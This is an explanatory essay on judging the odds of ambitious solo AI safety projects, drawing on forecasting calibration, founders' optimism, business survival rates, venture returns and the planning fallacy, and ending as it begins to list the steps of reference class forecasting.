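# Estimating the odds of success for ambitious solo projects in AI safety

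## What does it mean to give the odds of an ambitious project?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including global catastrophe. Much of it happens inside companies, universities and institutes, but some takes the form of ambitious solo projects, which one person leads, often without an institution. These projects aim for a large effect and will probably not achieve it. Whoever starts one has to judge its chances, and so does the funder who reads the application. Suppose a researcher plans to spend a year alone on a new alignment method, a way of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, and tells a funder that the method has a 10% chance of working.

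The funder can't do much with that number until the researcher explains what "working" means.

### Four levels of success

The researcher might have any of four outcomes in mind. The table lists them for the alignment method and for a comparable policy project. The percentages are only illustrative.

| Level of success | Alignment method | Policy proposal | Chance, given the level above | Overall chance |
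|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The researcher finishes the work | A paper with test results | A published draft rule | 70% | 70% |
| 2. Other people use it | Other researchers build on the method | Legislators' staff take up the draft | 30% | 21% |
| 3. It changes what a laboratory or government does | A leading developer trains its models this way | A government adopts the rule | 20% | 4.2% |
| 4. It reduces the risk of catastrophe | The models become less likely to cause one | Compliance makes one less likely | 50% | 2.1% |

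Each level requires the one above it in the table, so the chance falls at every step unless the next step is certain. The chance of reaching the last level is the product of the chances at each step, 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.021, or about 2%. An applicant could honestly tell one funder 70% and another 2% about the same year of work, if the first figure is for the first level and the second is for the last. Real projects can sometimes skip a level, since a laboratory might pick up an idea from a draft that its writer never completes. The simplest fix is to count whatever version other people took up as "finished".

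A forecast also needs a date and some way of checking it. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked at old long-range forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and found many too vague to judge. Anyone can check a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. But a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is hard to judge, because the forecasters didn't say how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. "The method will work" is vague in the same way. A checkable version would be "By December 2028, at least two groups with no tie to the researcher will have published results that use the method."

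Even a project that reaches the last level may have little counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens with the project and what would have happened without it. If another team would have published the same method six months later, the project made it available six months sooner. If the researcher would have spent the year on something better, the project's impact may be negative. People in the field disagree about the counterfactual impact of some widely pursued research. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, praised people who had taken risks on ambitious safety research that has not succeeded. A commenter posting as Buck replied that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what goes on inside neural networks, was probably bad for the field overall because of what the people working on it could have done instead. Funders also have to consider what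 their grant would change. A researcher who would otherwise do the year's work on savings may have excellent odds, but the grant would not improve them.

### Probability, calibration and resolution

The 10% is a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly a person expects the project to succeed, given what they know. It can't be measured as a frequency, because nobody can run the researcher's year a thousand times and count the successes. In betting terms, someone with a degree of belief of 10% would regard $10 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the project succeeds. The researcher and the funder can hold different degrees of belief without either making an arithmetic mistake, because they know different things.

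A single outcome hardly tests a degree of belief, because a project with a 10% chance will sometimes succeed and usually fail, and so will one with a 3% chance. Over many forecasts, we can check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match outcomes. About one in ten of the things a forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen. Good calibration alone doesn't show skill because, as Muehlhauser points out, anyone can look well calibrated by giving 50% to heads on each flip of a fair coin. Those forecasts lack resolution, which is how well forecasts separate the cases that succeed from those that fail.

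The Brier score takes both into account. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

A lower sum is better. A forecast of 10% adds 0.01 to the sum if the project fails and 0.81 if it succeeds. For example, three people might each forecast the same 100 projects, of which 10 will succeed.

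| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% for every project | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Ben | 30% for 20 projects, of which 6 succeed; 5% for the other 80, of which 4 succeed | 0 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Carl | 30% for every project | 0.04 | 0 | 0.13 |

Each score in the table equals 0.09 plus the calibration error minus the resolution. The 0.09 is the share of projects that succeed times the share that fail (0.1 × 0.9), and no forecaster can change it. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the odds a forecaster gave and how often those projects succeeded. Carl was off by 20 percentage points throughout, so his calibration error is 0.2², or 0.04. Resolution is the average squared gap between the success rate in each of the forecaster's groups and the overall rate of 10%.

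Ana and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, and their scores differ by only 0.01, but Ben's forecasts are much more useful to a funder. A funder who has money for twenty projects and only Ana's forecasts must choose at random and can expect two successes. If the funder instead chooses the twenty projects Ben rates most likely to succeed, six will succeed.

Brier scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Someone who gives 1% to each of a hundred projects, one of which succeeds, scores about 0.01 without any ability to tell the projects apart. So comparing forecasters' scores is fair only when they have answered the same questions. Muehlhauser gives the example that people who forecast sports or weather might score better than people who forecast new social movements merely because their subject is easier.

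### Inside view and outside view

The researcher may have reached 10% by reasoning that the theorem looks provable, the experiments need only modest computing, and an earlier attempt failed for a reason that no longer applies. This is the inside view, an estimate that starts from the details of the plan and the person. The outside view starts from past cases chosen for comparison, called the reference class, and the share of them that succeeded, called the base rate. If 60 people had each spent a year working alone on an alignment method, and other researchers later used three of the results, the base rate for that level of success would be 5%.

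The estimate depends heavily on the choice of reference class. The project can be described as a one-year grant to an individual, a proposed alignment method, or machine learning research by someone without a supervisor, and each description brings in different past cases. Narrowing the class removes cases that have little to do with the project but leaves fewer to count. The class also has to match the level of success in question. The share of grantees who published a paper gives a base rate for finishing, but not for changing what a laboratory does.

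The two views can be combined by starting from the base rate and adjusting it for the details of the case. Muehlhauser reported that many of Open Philanthropy's staff knew it was often best to start a forecast from a base rate when one was available. It is harder to say how much to adjust, and people have long disputed whether any reference class applies to a goal that nobody has reached.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

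People often call the founder or researcher behind an ambitious project overconfident, and the word covers several different mistakes. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separated three of them, using students who take a ten-question quiz.

*Overestimation* is rating one's own results or chances too high. A student who got three answers right but believes she got five has overestimated her score. The researcher overestimates by writing 10% in the application when the evidence supports 2%.

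*Overplacement* is rating oneself too high relative to others. In the quiz example, a student overplaces herself if she guesses that her score was the best in the class when half the class did better. This can happen without overestimation. A researcher who correctly gives their own project a 2% chance of success, but underestimates the chance for everyone else's projects at 0.5%, has overplaced their own.

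*Overprecision* is being too sure of one's estimate. Moore and Healy imagine a hundred students who are each at least 90% sure they scored below five, when 20 of them scored above it. In a project, this mistake is easiest to see in estimates of quantities, such as when a researcher is nearly certain the work will take between eleven and thirteen months.

Moore and Healy found that roughly 64% of empirical studies of overconfidence concern overestimation, 31% overprecision and 5% overplacement. They also warn that a common experimental design confounds overestimation with overprecision. Experimenters ask people how sure they are, from 50% to 100%, that they picked the right one of two answers, so a figure that is too high reflects both an overestimate of performance and too much certainty. With long shots, one error can occur without the other. Someone who gives a 10% chance to a project whose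 real chance is 2% has overestimated it, but is *less* sure of the most likely outcome, failure, than the evidence warrants.

### Who takes on these projects, and who pays

Some people who take on these projects are independent researchers. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, one of them explains that "independent" means self-employed, and reports earning about $90,000 a year from grants, with applications that each took about a day to write and were decided in about a month. *My trial period as an independent alignment researcher* focuses on the difficulties of choosing a direction, knowing when to drop it, and not knowing whether there will be another grant. Others are policy advocates or founders of small organizations who begin alone and hope to hire.

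For years many of them applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which gave small grants to individuals and new projects. According to EA Funds, the charitable programme that housed it, the fund made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each. Its managers closed it in 2026. Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives several reasons, including the managers' other work and the legal complications of unusual grants, such as those to individuals or for work close to policy. EA Funds has started a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, with grants typically below $150,000. Most of the old fund's remaining money will go out through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors share evaluators and split the cost of grants. Its first round was expected to give away $15 million to $25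 million.

Coefficient Giving is by far the biggest funder in AI safety, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking grants. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion on the way for 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about ten times what the Long-Term Future Fund gave out in its whole existence. The *Bulletin* notes that Coefficient Giving usually finds grantees through its own research rather than applications. It does want more founders, though, and its *Project Tailwind* (2026) is an open call for them.

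This dominance may not last. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, will move $350 million in 2026, and that the OpenAI Foundation will give $250 million after giving nothing in 2025. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the seven founders of the AI company Anthropic have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price of its stock market debut. How much of that will reach AI safety is unknown.

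Applicants to Lightcone Commons don't have to give any odds. The platform's *Apply* asks what they are working on, what the money would do, and who is involved, along with some logistical details. Lightcone Commons warns funders that "very few reliable proxies" separate good grants from poor ones, and that applicants have an incentive to pitch themselves aggressively.

### Why the odds are hard to estimate

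Forecasters improve when they find out quickly and clearly whether they were right. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran the best-known studies of expert political forecasting, asked for predictions up to 25 years ahead. When he published his results in 2005, only a few of even the ten-year predictions had come due. It could easily take as long to learn whether a new alignment method is useful. Muehlhauser observes that a proper experiment on long-range forecasting would take at least ten years to produce each result.

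Waiting does not always settle the matter either. A follow-up study that Muehlhauser commissioned included a forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources it found for the true figure disagreed substantially. Influence on a laboratory is far harder to trace than a census figure. Braun started listing ambitious safety research that had "not panned out (or have yet to pan out!)" but gave up, uneasy about including or leaving out anyone's work without a more thorough analysis. Coefficient Giving can report its spending to the nearest million, but describes those sums as only a proxy for the opportunities it is finding.

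There may never be an outcome against which to score a forecast that a project will reduce the risk of catastrophe. If a project cuts the risk from 10% to 9.9%, the world will look the same as it would have without the project, whether or not the catastrophe happens. A funder can check the calibration of forecasts about whether projects will be finished, whether others will use them and, with some effort, whether they will lead to changes at a laboratory or in government, but has only arguments for judging their effect on catastrophic risk.

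Finally, there have been few attempts, and some of the goals are new. Hundreds of small grants exist, but they funded many different things, and twenty or fewer people may have tried anything close to a given plan. Nobody has yet shown how to keep control of an AI system far more capable than people, but a lack of successes in a short record is only limited evidence of low odds. If twenty independent projects each had a 10% chance of success, all of them would fail about 12% of the time, compared with about 67% of the time if each had a 2% chance. Twenty failures are therefore about five and a half times as likely under the lower figure, which is not enough to rule out the higher one.

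## How do founders' expectations compare with what happens to their firms?

The record on business founders is far longer than the one on AI safety researchers. Americans opened 1.3 million business locations in 2023, the government tracks how many stay open, and researchers have asked thousands of founders what they expected. Founders are also in a similar position to the researcher with the 10% estimate, since both risk a year or more on their own plan and ability.

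### What new owners expect

*Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) reports the best-known survey, which was conducted in 1985. It covered 2,994 members of an American small-business association who had become owners in the previous year or so. About 64% had started their firms and 30% had bought them. Nearly half were in retail. Half had invested at least $20,000, and the typical owner worked 60 hours a week or more.

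Owners answered the survey question "What are the odds of your business succeeding?" and then the same question about "any business like yours", each on a scale from 0 to 10 chances in 10.

| Answer | Own business | Any business like it |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 8.1 in 10 | 5.9 in 10 |
| At least 5 in 10 | 95% of owners | 78% of owners |
| At least 7 in 10 | 81% | 39% |
| 10 in 10 | 33% | 11% |

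Cooper and colleagues compared the odds each owner gave their own business with the odds they gave similar ones. Of the owners, 68% gave their own business better odds, 27% gave it the same odds, and 5% gave it worse odds.

They also checked whether owners with better prospects were more hopeful. Earlier studies had linked success to nine characteristics, including education, previous ownership, starting capital and having partners. Together these explained only about 1% of the variation in the odds that owners gave themselves. Owners with more education or capital were slightly more hopeful, but overall the poorly prepared were as confident as the well prepared. Owners who had been in business for 16 months or more were as hopeful as those who had just started. If preparation does help a business, the owners' estimates had less resolution than they could have had. But the earlier studies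 were few and did not always agree, so the nine characteristics may not have been good predictors.

It is less clear how far 8.1 in 10 was from the truth, because nobody told the owners what "succeeding" meant or by what date. About 80% of the American business locations that opened in 2013 were still operating a year later, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so owners who took success to mean lasting a year could say 8 in 10 and be well calibrated. Cooper and colleagues thought 5 in 10 would be realistic because, in older studies, between 50% and 71% of businesses had closed or changed hands within five years, but that measure counts profitable sales as failures.

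The vagueness matters less for the gap between 8.1 and 5.9, because neither question defined success. Some owners were surely right that their business was better than others like it. But it is hard to see how all 68% who thought so could be right when only 5% thought theirs was worse, unless the surveyed firms were unusually good. They may have been, to a degree, because the survey missed firms that had already closed.

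The timing of the survey probably also made the answers more optimistic. All the owners had already committed themselves, and people tend to think better of an option once they have chosen it. Psychologists have found this with jobs, political candidates and bets on horses. The survey therefore doesn't measure how hopeful the owners were while they were still deciding, which is when a funder reads an application.

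Cassar (2010), in *Are Individuals Entering Self-Employment Overly Optimistic?*, avoided some of these problems by following Americans who were still setting up their businesses. They overestimated the probability that their efforts would lead to an operating business, an outcome anyone can check. Those who did get a business running had overestimated its future sales and number of employees. Founders who had drawn up projected financial statements were even more over-optimistic about sales. Cassar attributes this to the inside view, in which working through the details of a plan makes its success easier to picture. A careful budget and timetable are therefore not evidence to a funder that an applicant's estimate of the odds is realistic.

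### An experiment on entering a market

Surveys have trouble separating overconfidence from a taste for risk, because someone who correctly sees a 10% chance might start the business anyway. Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, designed a laboratory game to tell the two apart. Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, describe the rules in detail:

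1. Each player has $10 and learns the market's capacity, which is two, four, six or eight firms.
2. All the players decide at the same moment whether to enter. Those who stay out keep their $10.
3. The experimenters rank the entrants. Those who rank within the capacity share $50, with more going to higher ranks. The others lose their $10.
4. In 12 rounds the ranking is random. In another 12 it depends on skill, as measured by puzzles or a quiz on sports and current events. Players know which kind of round they are in, but learn their ranks only after all 24 rounds.
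5. In every round, players also forecast how many people will enter.

With a capacity of four, for example, the prizes are $20, $15, $10 and $5. If *E* people enter a market with capacity *c*, and *E* is at least *c*, their combined profit is

50 − 10 × (*E* − *c*) dollars.

With a capacity of four, the entrants' combined profit is $10 if eight enter, zero if nine enter, and negative if ten enter.

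Camerer and Lovallo found that players entered more often when skill decided the ranking than when it was random, and that profits fell as a result. A taste for risk can't explain the difference, because the random rounds showed how much risk the same players would accept when skill was irrelevant. Entry was highest in sessions for which the invitation had said that pay would depend on skill. The people who volunteered for those sessions presumably thought they were good at quizzes, but they seem to have overlooked that everyone else in the room had volunteered for the same reason. Camerer and Lovallo called this reference group neglect.

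Most players forecast the number of entrants without bias, which helped to rule out the explanation that they entered because they underestimated how many others would. They expected a crowded market with low profits for the average entrant, but expected to do better than average themselves.

The result has not held up well. Six of the original eight sessions included only men. Danková and Servátka repeated the experiment with 59 men and 59 women and found only very weak evidence that profits were lower in the skill rounds. Inviting people to a contest of skill reduced entry instead of raising it, mainly because the women who volunteered entered less often. This was sensible, since these women did worse than the men on the quiz. In a second experiment, Danková and Servátka ranked players by how well they did at addition and found no extra entry in the skill rounds and no effect from the invitation.

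Moore and Cain (2007) varied the difficulty of a contest and found excess entry when it was easy but not when it was hard. People in such experiments often overestimate how well they will do at a hard task but still expect to do worse than others, perhaps because they notice their own trouble with it more than other people's. Unsolved problems in AI safety are very hard. If the same pattern applies, many people who could contribute may be staying away because they wrongly think others are better suited, while those who do start still overestimate their chances.

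Actual founders also seem to think too little about their competitors. In *What Competition?*, Moore, Oesch and Zietsma (2007) studied founders, professionals who had considered founding a firm but decided against it, and participants in a market-entry experiment. All three groups based their decision mainly on how competent they thought they were and paid relatively little attention to the strength of the competition. This led to too much confidence when people felt competent and too little when they didn't.

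### Disappointment without bias

Founders as a group can be disappointed even if people's estimates are right on average, because people who overestimate their chances are more likely to start a firm. Hogarth and Karelaia, in *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*, argue that this is enough to produce many of the failures that others attribute to overconfidence.

Suppose 200 people are each considering a project and will start only if they think it has at least a 15% chance of success. The true chance is 10% for half of them and 20% for the other half, but nobody knows their own. In each half, 50 people estimate their chance 8 percentage points too low and 50 estimate it 8 points too high.

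| True chance | Estimate | People | Do they start? | Successes if estimates were right | Successes if all 50 started |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 50 | No | 1 | 5 |
| 10% | 18% | 50 | Yes | 9 | 5 |
| 20% | 12% | 50 | No | 6 | 10 |
| 20% | 28% | 50 | Yes | 14 | 10 |

The 200 people are unbiased as a group, since their estimates imply 30 successes and 30 would succeed if everyone started. But the 100 who start expect 23 successes and get 15. Those who stay out underestimate their successes by just as much as a group, and 50 of them should have started. Nobody sees their mistakes because their projects never have an outcome.

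Hogarth and Karelaia worked this out for a more realistic case, in which would-be founders vary in skill and have only an imperfect estimate of it. They simulated 50,000 groups of 100 people for each set of assumptions. In one market, only the most skilled 16% could succeed. Even when the correlation between people's estimates and their true skill was 0.9, far higher than anyone could hope for in practice, 8% of those who entered failed, and about ten of every sixteen people who could have succeeded stayed out. When they lowered the correlation to 0.5 and made people underestimate themselves by a wide margin on average, 22% of entrants to the same market still failed.

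This makes surveys like the one from 1985 hard to interpret. They leave out people who considered starting a business and decided against it, so the owners surveyed would rate themselves too highly whether or not people in general do. Cassar's study has the same problem to a lesser degree, because its participants were at an early stage but had already decided to try.

Hogarth and Karelaia also question whether the market-entry game shows overconfidence. When prizes are few and losing is costly, few people should enter a lottery, but people with reason to think they are skilled should enter a contest of skill. More entry in the skill rounds therefore does not prove that players were overconfident. This argument addresses only part of the result, because in their model each founder has to meet a fixed standard, whereas in the game a player's success depended on who else entered, and players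 forecast the number of entrants well.

Selection only partly excuses the founders for expecting 23 successes. They still made a mistake, though it wasn't a general tendency to hope for too much. Someone who knows that their estimates are unreliable should move an unusually high one towards the average before acting on it. In the example, people whose first impression was 18% should have suspected that it was too high. Founders who corrected their estimates properly would still fail often, but about as often as they expected.

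Both explanations imply that an applicant who tells a funder the project has a 10% chance of success is probably estimating too high, but they imply different remedies. Telling everyone to expect less makes sense if people are too hopeful in general. If their errors are mostly random, that advice would prevent some failures but also deter people who should have started. Hogarth and Karelaia found that making people more confident led to fewer missed opportunities but more failures, while making their estimates more accurate reduced both. To improve accuracy, they suggest studying the industry in detail and getting a lot of practice with accurate feedback.

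Both explanations are probably partly right. Random error could produce much of the gap between the odds owners gave themselves and the odds they gave others. But one in three owners said that success was certain, and random error can't plausibly explain why so many owners of new shops and restaurants gave that answer.

### How long businesses last

Survival rates for American businesses have been very stable. The table combines figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the SBA Office of Advocacy's *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026), and WFTV's *Florida private-sector business survival rate falls to 45.2%* (2026).

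| Business locations | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US average, 1994–2022 | – | 67.7% | 49.2% | 33.9% |
| US, opened in 2013 | 79.6% | 68.9% | 50.6% | 34.7% |
| The same, professional, scientific and technical services only | 77.0% | 66.0% | 46.3% | 30.9% |
| Florida, opened in the year to March 2021 | 76.6% | 65.5% | 45.2% | – |

*Half of new US companies disappear within 5 years* (Rim, 2025) reports that 51.6% of US businesses founded in March 2019 survived five years, a period that included the pandemic. Later groups may be doing worse. Florida's five-year survival rate fell by about four percentage points in a single year, and Axios reported that an above-average share of US businesses started in 2022 closed within three years, after interest rates and prices rose quickly. Differences between industries are larger. About half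 of the farming, forestry and fishing businesses that opened in 2013 lasted ten years, compared with a quarter of those in mining, oil and gas.

A business's risk of closing falls as it ages. About one in five of the 2013 group closed in the first year, but the SBA Office of Advocacy reports that 69.5% of businesses that reach five years also reach ten. A funder assessing an organization that has already lasted five years should therefore use the 69.5% figure, not the 33.9% for new ones.

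These are only rough base rates for someone working alone. They cover only businesses with employees, and 82% of small businesses in the United States have none. They also count locations, so a chain that shuts one shop adds a closure, as WFTV points out. They don't record why a location closed.

How far owners' expectations exceed results depends heavily on whether every closure counts as a failure. Hogarth and Karelaia cite a 2003 study by Brian Headd in which roughly half of firms closed within four years, but only about two-thirds of the owners of those closed firms considered the business unsuccessful when it closed. By the owners' own standards, about 33% of all the firms had failed, and the other 67% had either survived or closed successfully. An average expectation of 8.1 in 10 is 14 percentage points above that success rate, compared with 31 points if every closure counts as a failure.

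### A few large successes

Most businesses that survive stay small, whereas someone starting an ambitious solo project hopes for a large effect, so start-ups funded by venture capital are a closer comparison. Their investors expect most to fail and count on a few to make up for the rest. *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think* (Levine, 2014) reports figures from the investment firm Correlation Ventures on more than 21,000 investments made between 2004 and 2013.

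| Returned for each dollar invested | Share of investments |
|---|---|
| Less than $1 | 64.8% |
| $1 to $5 | 25.3% |
| $5 to $10 | 5.9% |
| $10 to $20 | 2.5% |
| $20 to $50 | 1.1% |
| $50 or more | 0.4% |

Almost two-thirds of the investments lost money, and one in 25 returned at least ten dollars for every dollar invested. If all the investments were the same size and each returned only the lowest amount in its row, the top 4% would account for about 55% of all the money returned, a pattern economists call skewed payoffs.

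With payoffs like these, the probability of "success" can be 35% or 0.4%, depending on how large a payoff counts as success. The figures also cover only companies that professional investors had already chosen from a much larger pool of applicants. A founder who hasn't yet persuaded any investor should expect worse odds.

Having founded a company before improves a founder's odds little unless that company succeeded. *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner, Lerner and Scharfstein, 2010) counted a venture-backed company as a success if it went public. Founders who had already succeeded once had about a 30% chance of succeeding with their next company. The chance was about 20% for first-time founders and barely higher for founders whose previous company had not succeeded.

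Part of the advantage seems to be skill, since founders who had started a company in a good industry at a good time tended to do so again. But success also attracts better employees, customers and investors, which would help even a founder who had only been lucky the first time. In either case, founders who had already taken a company public still had only a 30% chance of succeeding again. A researcher with one influential paper can likewise expect better odds than a newcomer, but will still probably fail.

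### One founder or several

Investors have long preferred teams. Cooper and colleagues cite several older studies of manufacturing and technology companies in which teams did better than single founders. Partners have more skills between them and can keep each other going when things go badly.

However, in *Sole Survivors*, Greenberg and Mollick (2018) studied businesses that had raised money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and found that those with a single founder lasted longer than those started by teams. Businesses with a single founder also had higher revenue than those started by pairs, and did about as well as those started by larger teams.

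Both sets of findings may be right. A company that makes complicated machinery needs several kinds of expert from the beginning, while one person can often design and sell a board game. Founders also don't end up working alone at random. Some don't need a partner and others couldn't get anyone to join them, and a successful Kickstarter campaign would screen out many of the second group. The safest conclusion is that a funder has little reason to mark down a project for having only one founder if that person has already shown they can get something made and find people who want it.

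The share of new start-ups with one founder rose from about 24% in 2019 to about 36% in the first half of 2025, according to the *Solo Founders Report* (2025) from Carta, a company that keeps ownership records for start-ups. AI tools that write code and handle routine work are a plausible cause. If so, the older studies may overstate the disadvantage of working alone, but it will take years to find out how the recent companies do.

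In research, small teams tend to produce a different kind of work from large ones. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology*, examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They measured how far each one had displaced the work it built on, by looking at what later authors cited:

Disruption = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

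Here *a* is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, *b* is the number that cite both, and *c* is the number that cite only its references. The score runs from −1 to 1. If 60 later works cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only its references, the score is (60 − 20) / 100, or 0.4. A high score suggests that the paper gave people a new starting point, and a low score suggests that it added to an existing line of work.

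Disruption fell steadily as teams grew. Single-author papers were as likely as papers by teams of five to be among the most cited 5%, and 72% more likely to be among the most disruptive 5%. This is encouraging for someone who wants to start a new line of research alone. But Wu, Wang and Evans could only count finished, released work. If people working alone abandon more of their projects, a solo attempt could have worse odds than a team's even though the finished papers compare well. A disruptive paper also isn't necessarily correct or useful.

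### What carries over to AI safety

The effect of selection should carry over to AI safety almost unchanged, because it only requires that people act on imperfect estimates of their chances. It may even be stronger there. Hogarth and Karelaia expect people who enter a field to overrate themselves most when they have little basis for judging their own skill, for instance just after a technology has changed. Researchers in AI safety rarely get clear feedback on whether their work was useful, and the systems they study change every few months.

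Reference group neglect could also be a problem in grant rounds, though the evidence for it is now mixed. Someone who was the best mathematician in their department may overlook that most of the other applicants to a programme were the best in theirs. But competition does less harm in research than in the market-entry game. The fifth entrant in a market for four loses money, while a fifth attempt at an unsolved problem can still be worthwhile if it takes a different approach. An attempt that duplicates the other four has little counterfactual impact even if it works.

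Survival rates apply least well to AI safety projects. A restaurant stays open because customers pay for its meals, so its survival is at least some evidence that people value what it does. The people AI safety research is supposed to protect don't pay for it and mostly don't know it exists. Without a market price, a researcher can't judge the work by a year's sales, and a funder can't look up what others think it is worth.

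Funders decide how long a safety organization lasts, and they may have reasons unrelated to its work. The Long-Term Future Fund closed partly because its managers were busy with other things, which could leave a good project without support. When money is plentiful, as it has been in 2026, organizations that achieve little may survive for years. A project can also end because it succeeded, as when a researcher publishes a method, a laboratory adopts it, and the researcher takes a job there.

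The five-year survival rate of about one in two is therefore, at best, a guide to whether a new organization will still exist. It doesn't show whether anyone will use the organization's research, let alone whether a laboratory or government will act on it. The venture figures are a better guide to the range of outcomes, since they show many projects achieving little and a few mattering a great deal. But they don't account for harm. An investor can lose no more than the money invested, while a safety project can make things worse, for example by speeding up the development of dangerous systems or by persuading a government to adopt a bad rule.

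## How far do projects overrun their plans, and why?

A researcher who asks a funder for a year's money is forecasting both whether the method will work and how long the work will take. The second forecast is easier to check, and people tend to underestimate the time. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) named this error the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction*, which they published as an article in 1979. It means expecting a project to go better than similar past projects did, even when one knows how those projects went.

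One explanation is that planners take the inside view, forecasting from the details of their own project rather than from how similar projects turned out. For example, a builder finishes on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather holds. Each problem is unlikely, so the builder plans for none of them, but the chance of at least one may be large. If ten independent problems each have a 5% chance of delaying the work, the chance of a delay is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Adding a safety margin rarely helps enough, because planners keep the new estimate too close to the original.

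### A team that ignored the record

Kahneman's best-known example comes from his own work. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he describes leading a team in Israel in the 1970s that was writing a high-school course on judgement and decision making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long it would take to finish a draft. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

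Kahneman then asked the team's expert on curriculum design, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared after reaching the same stage. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. Yet Fox's own written estimate had been as hopeful as everyone else's. The team ignored his answer and finished eight years later, by which time the education ministry had lost interest, and no school ever used the course.

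### What people think about when they predict

One team's story proves little, but psychologists have since found the same bias in many ordinary tasks. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) phoned 37 Canadian psychology students who were close to finishing their final-year theses. They asked the students for their best estimate of when they would finish, and when they would finish if everything went as well or as poorly as it possibly could.

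| | Average days from the call | Share of students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 11% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 30% |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 | 49% |
| Actual | 55.5 | – |

The students took an average of 55.5 days, 1.6 times as long as their best estimates, and half missed even their worst-case date. The true average was longer, because that figure excludes four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later.

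The estimates were still informative. Students who predicted later dates tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. The estimates were too early, but that is fairly easy to correct with a record of past errors.

In a second study, students predicted when they would finish coursework and household jobs. They were 74% sure of meeting their own dates for coursework but met only 37% of them. Buehler and colleagues told some students in advance that they would check the predictions, and those students were just as optimistic. Finishing times closely followed external deadlines, but students' predictions hardly did. A grant's end date may therefore be a better guide to when a report will arrive than the timetable in the application.

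To find out why, Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while predicting when they would finish a task. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for the task, 7% were about their own past experience, and 3% were about what might go wrong. When asked, most could remember being late before, but they blamed temporary circumstances more often than they did when explaining a friend's lateness.

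Reminding people of their record was not enough to change this. In a fourth study, students had a week or two to complete a computer exercise that took about an hour. Those who first described how close to the deadline they usually finished were still too optimistic. The bias disappeared only in a group who also had to work out when they would finish if they kept to their usual habits, and describe how that could happen. In that group, 60% finished by the date they predicted, compared with 29% of students who had no help. But the group's predictions were too late as often as too early, and missed by 1.9 days on average, no better than the 1.8 days for students without help.

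A funder avoids the planner's optimism but may be too pessimistic. When Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when other students would finish, the observers relied more on past experience and predicted later dates than the actual ones.

### Large projects

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish economic geographer, has the largest collection of project outcomes, covering more than 16,000 projects from railways and dams to software and Olympic Games. *How Big Things Get Done* (Flyvbjerg and Gardner, 2023) reports that 47.9% of them came in on budget or better. Only 8.5% were both on budget and on time, and 0.5% met both targets and delivered the promised benefits.

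Some overruns come from deliberate understatement rather than the planning fallacy. Promoters sometimes know the real cost and understate it to get approval, which Flyvbjerg calls strategic misrepresentation. Students with a thesis to finish had little to gain from a false date, so their errors are better evidence of honest optimism than a transport minister's. Grant applicants are somewhere in between, since a short timetable makes their project look cheaper. Brunnermeier (2008) reviewed psychologists' experiments in *The Planning Fallacy* and concluded that people misplan more when rewarded for finishing quickly and less when rewarded for predicting accurately. A funder who favours fast timetables and never checks them afterwards therefore encourages inaccurate plans.

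Selection can also produce overruns even when individual estimates are unbiased. If ten contractors make honest bids for the same job and the client picks the lowest, that bid is almost certainly too low. This is an example of the optimizer's curse, in which the option with the best estimate tends to disappoint because selection favours overly optimistic estimates. Selection can't explain the students' results, because nobody chose their theses for having early finishing dates. In a grant round, it probably adds to the overruns caused by the planning fallacy.

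A funder can correct for the average overrun without knowing how much of it comes from each cause. The causes matter more if the funder announces the correction, because honest applicants won't change their plans, but those who were already deliberately understating their timetables may shorten them further.

### Reference class forecasting

Kahneman and Tversky proposed a procedure for correcting intuitive estimates, and Flyvbjerg later developed a version for construction called reference class forecasting. For a project's duration, the steps are:

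1. Choose a class of similar past projects.
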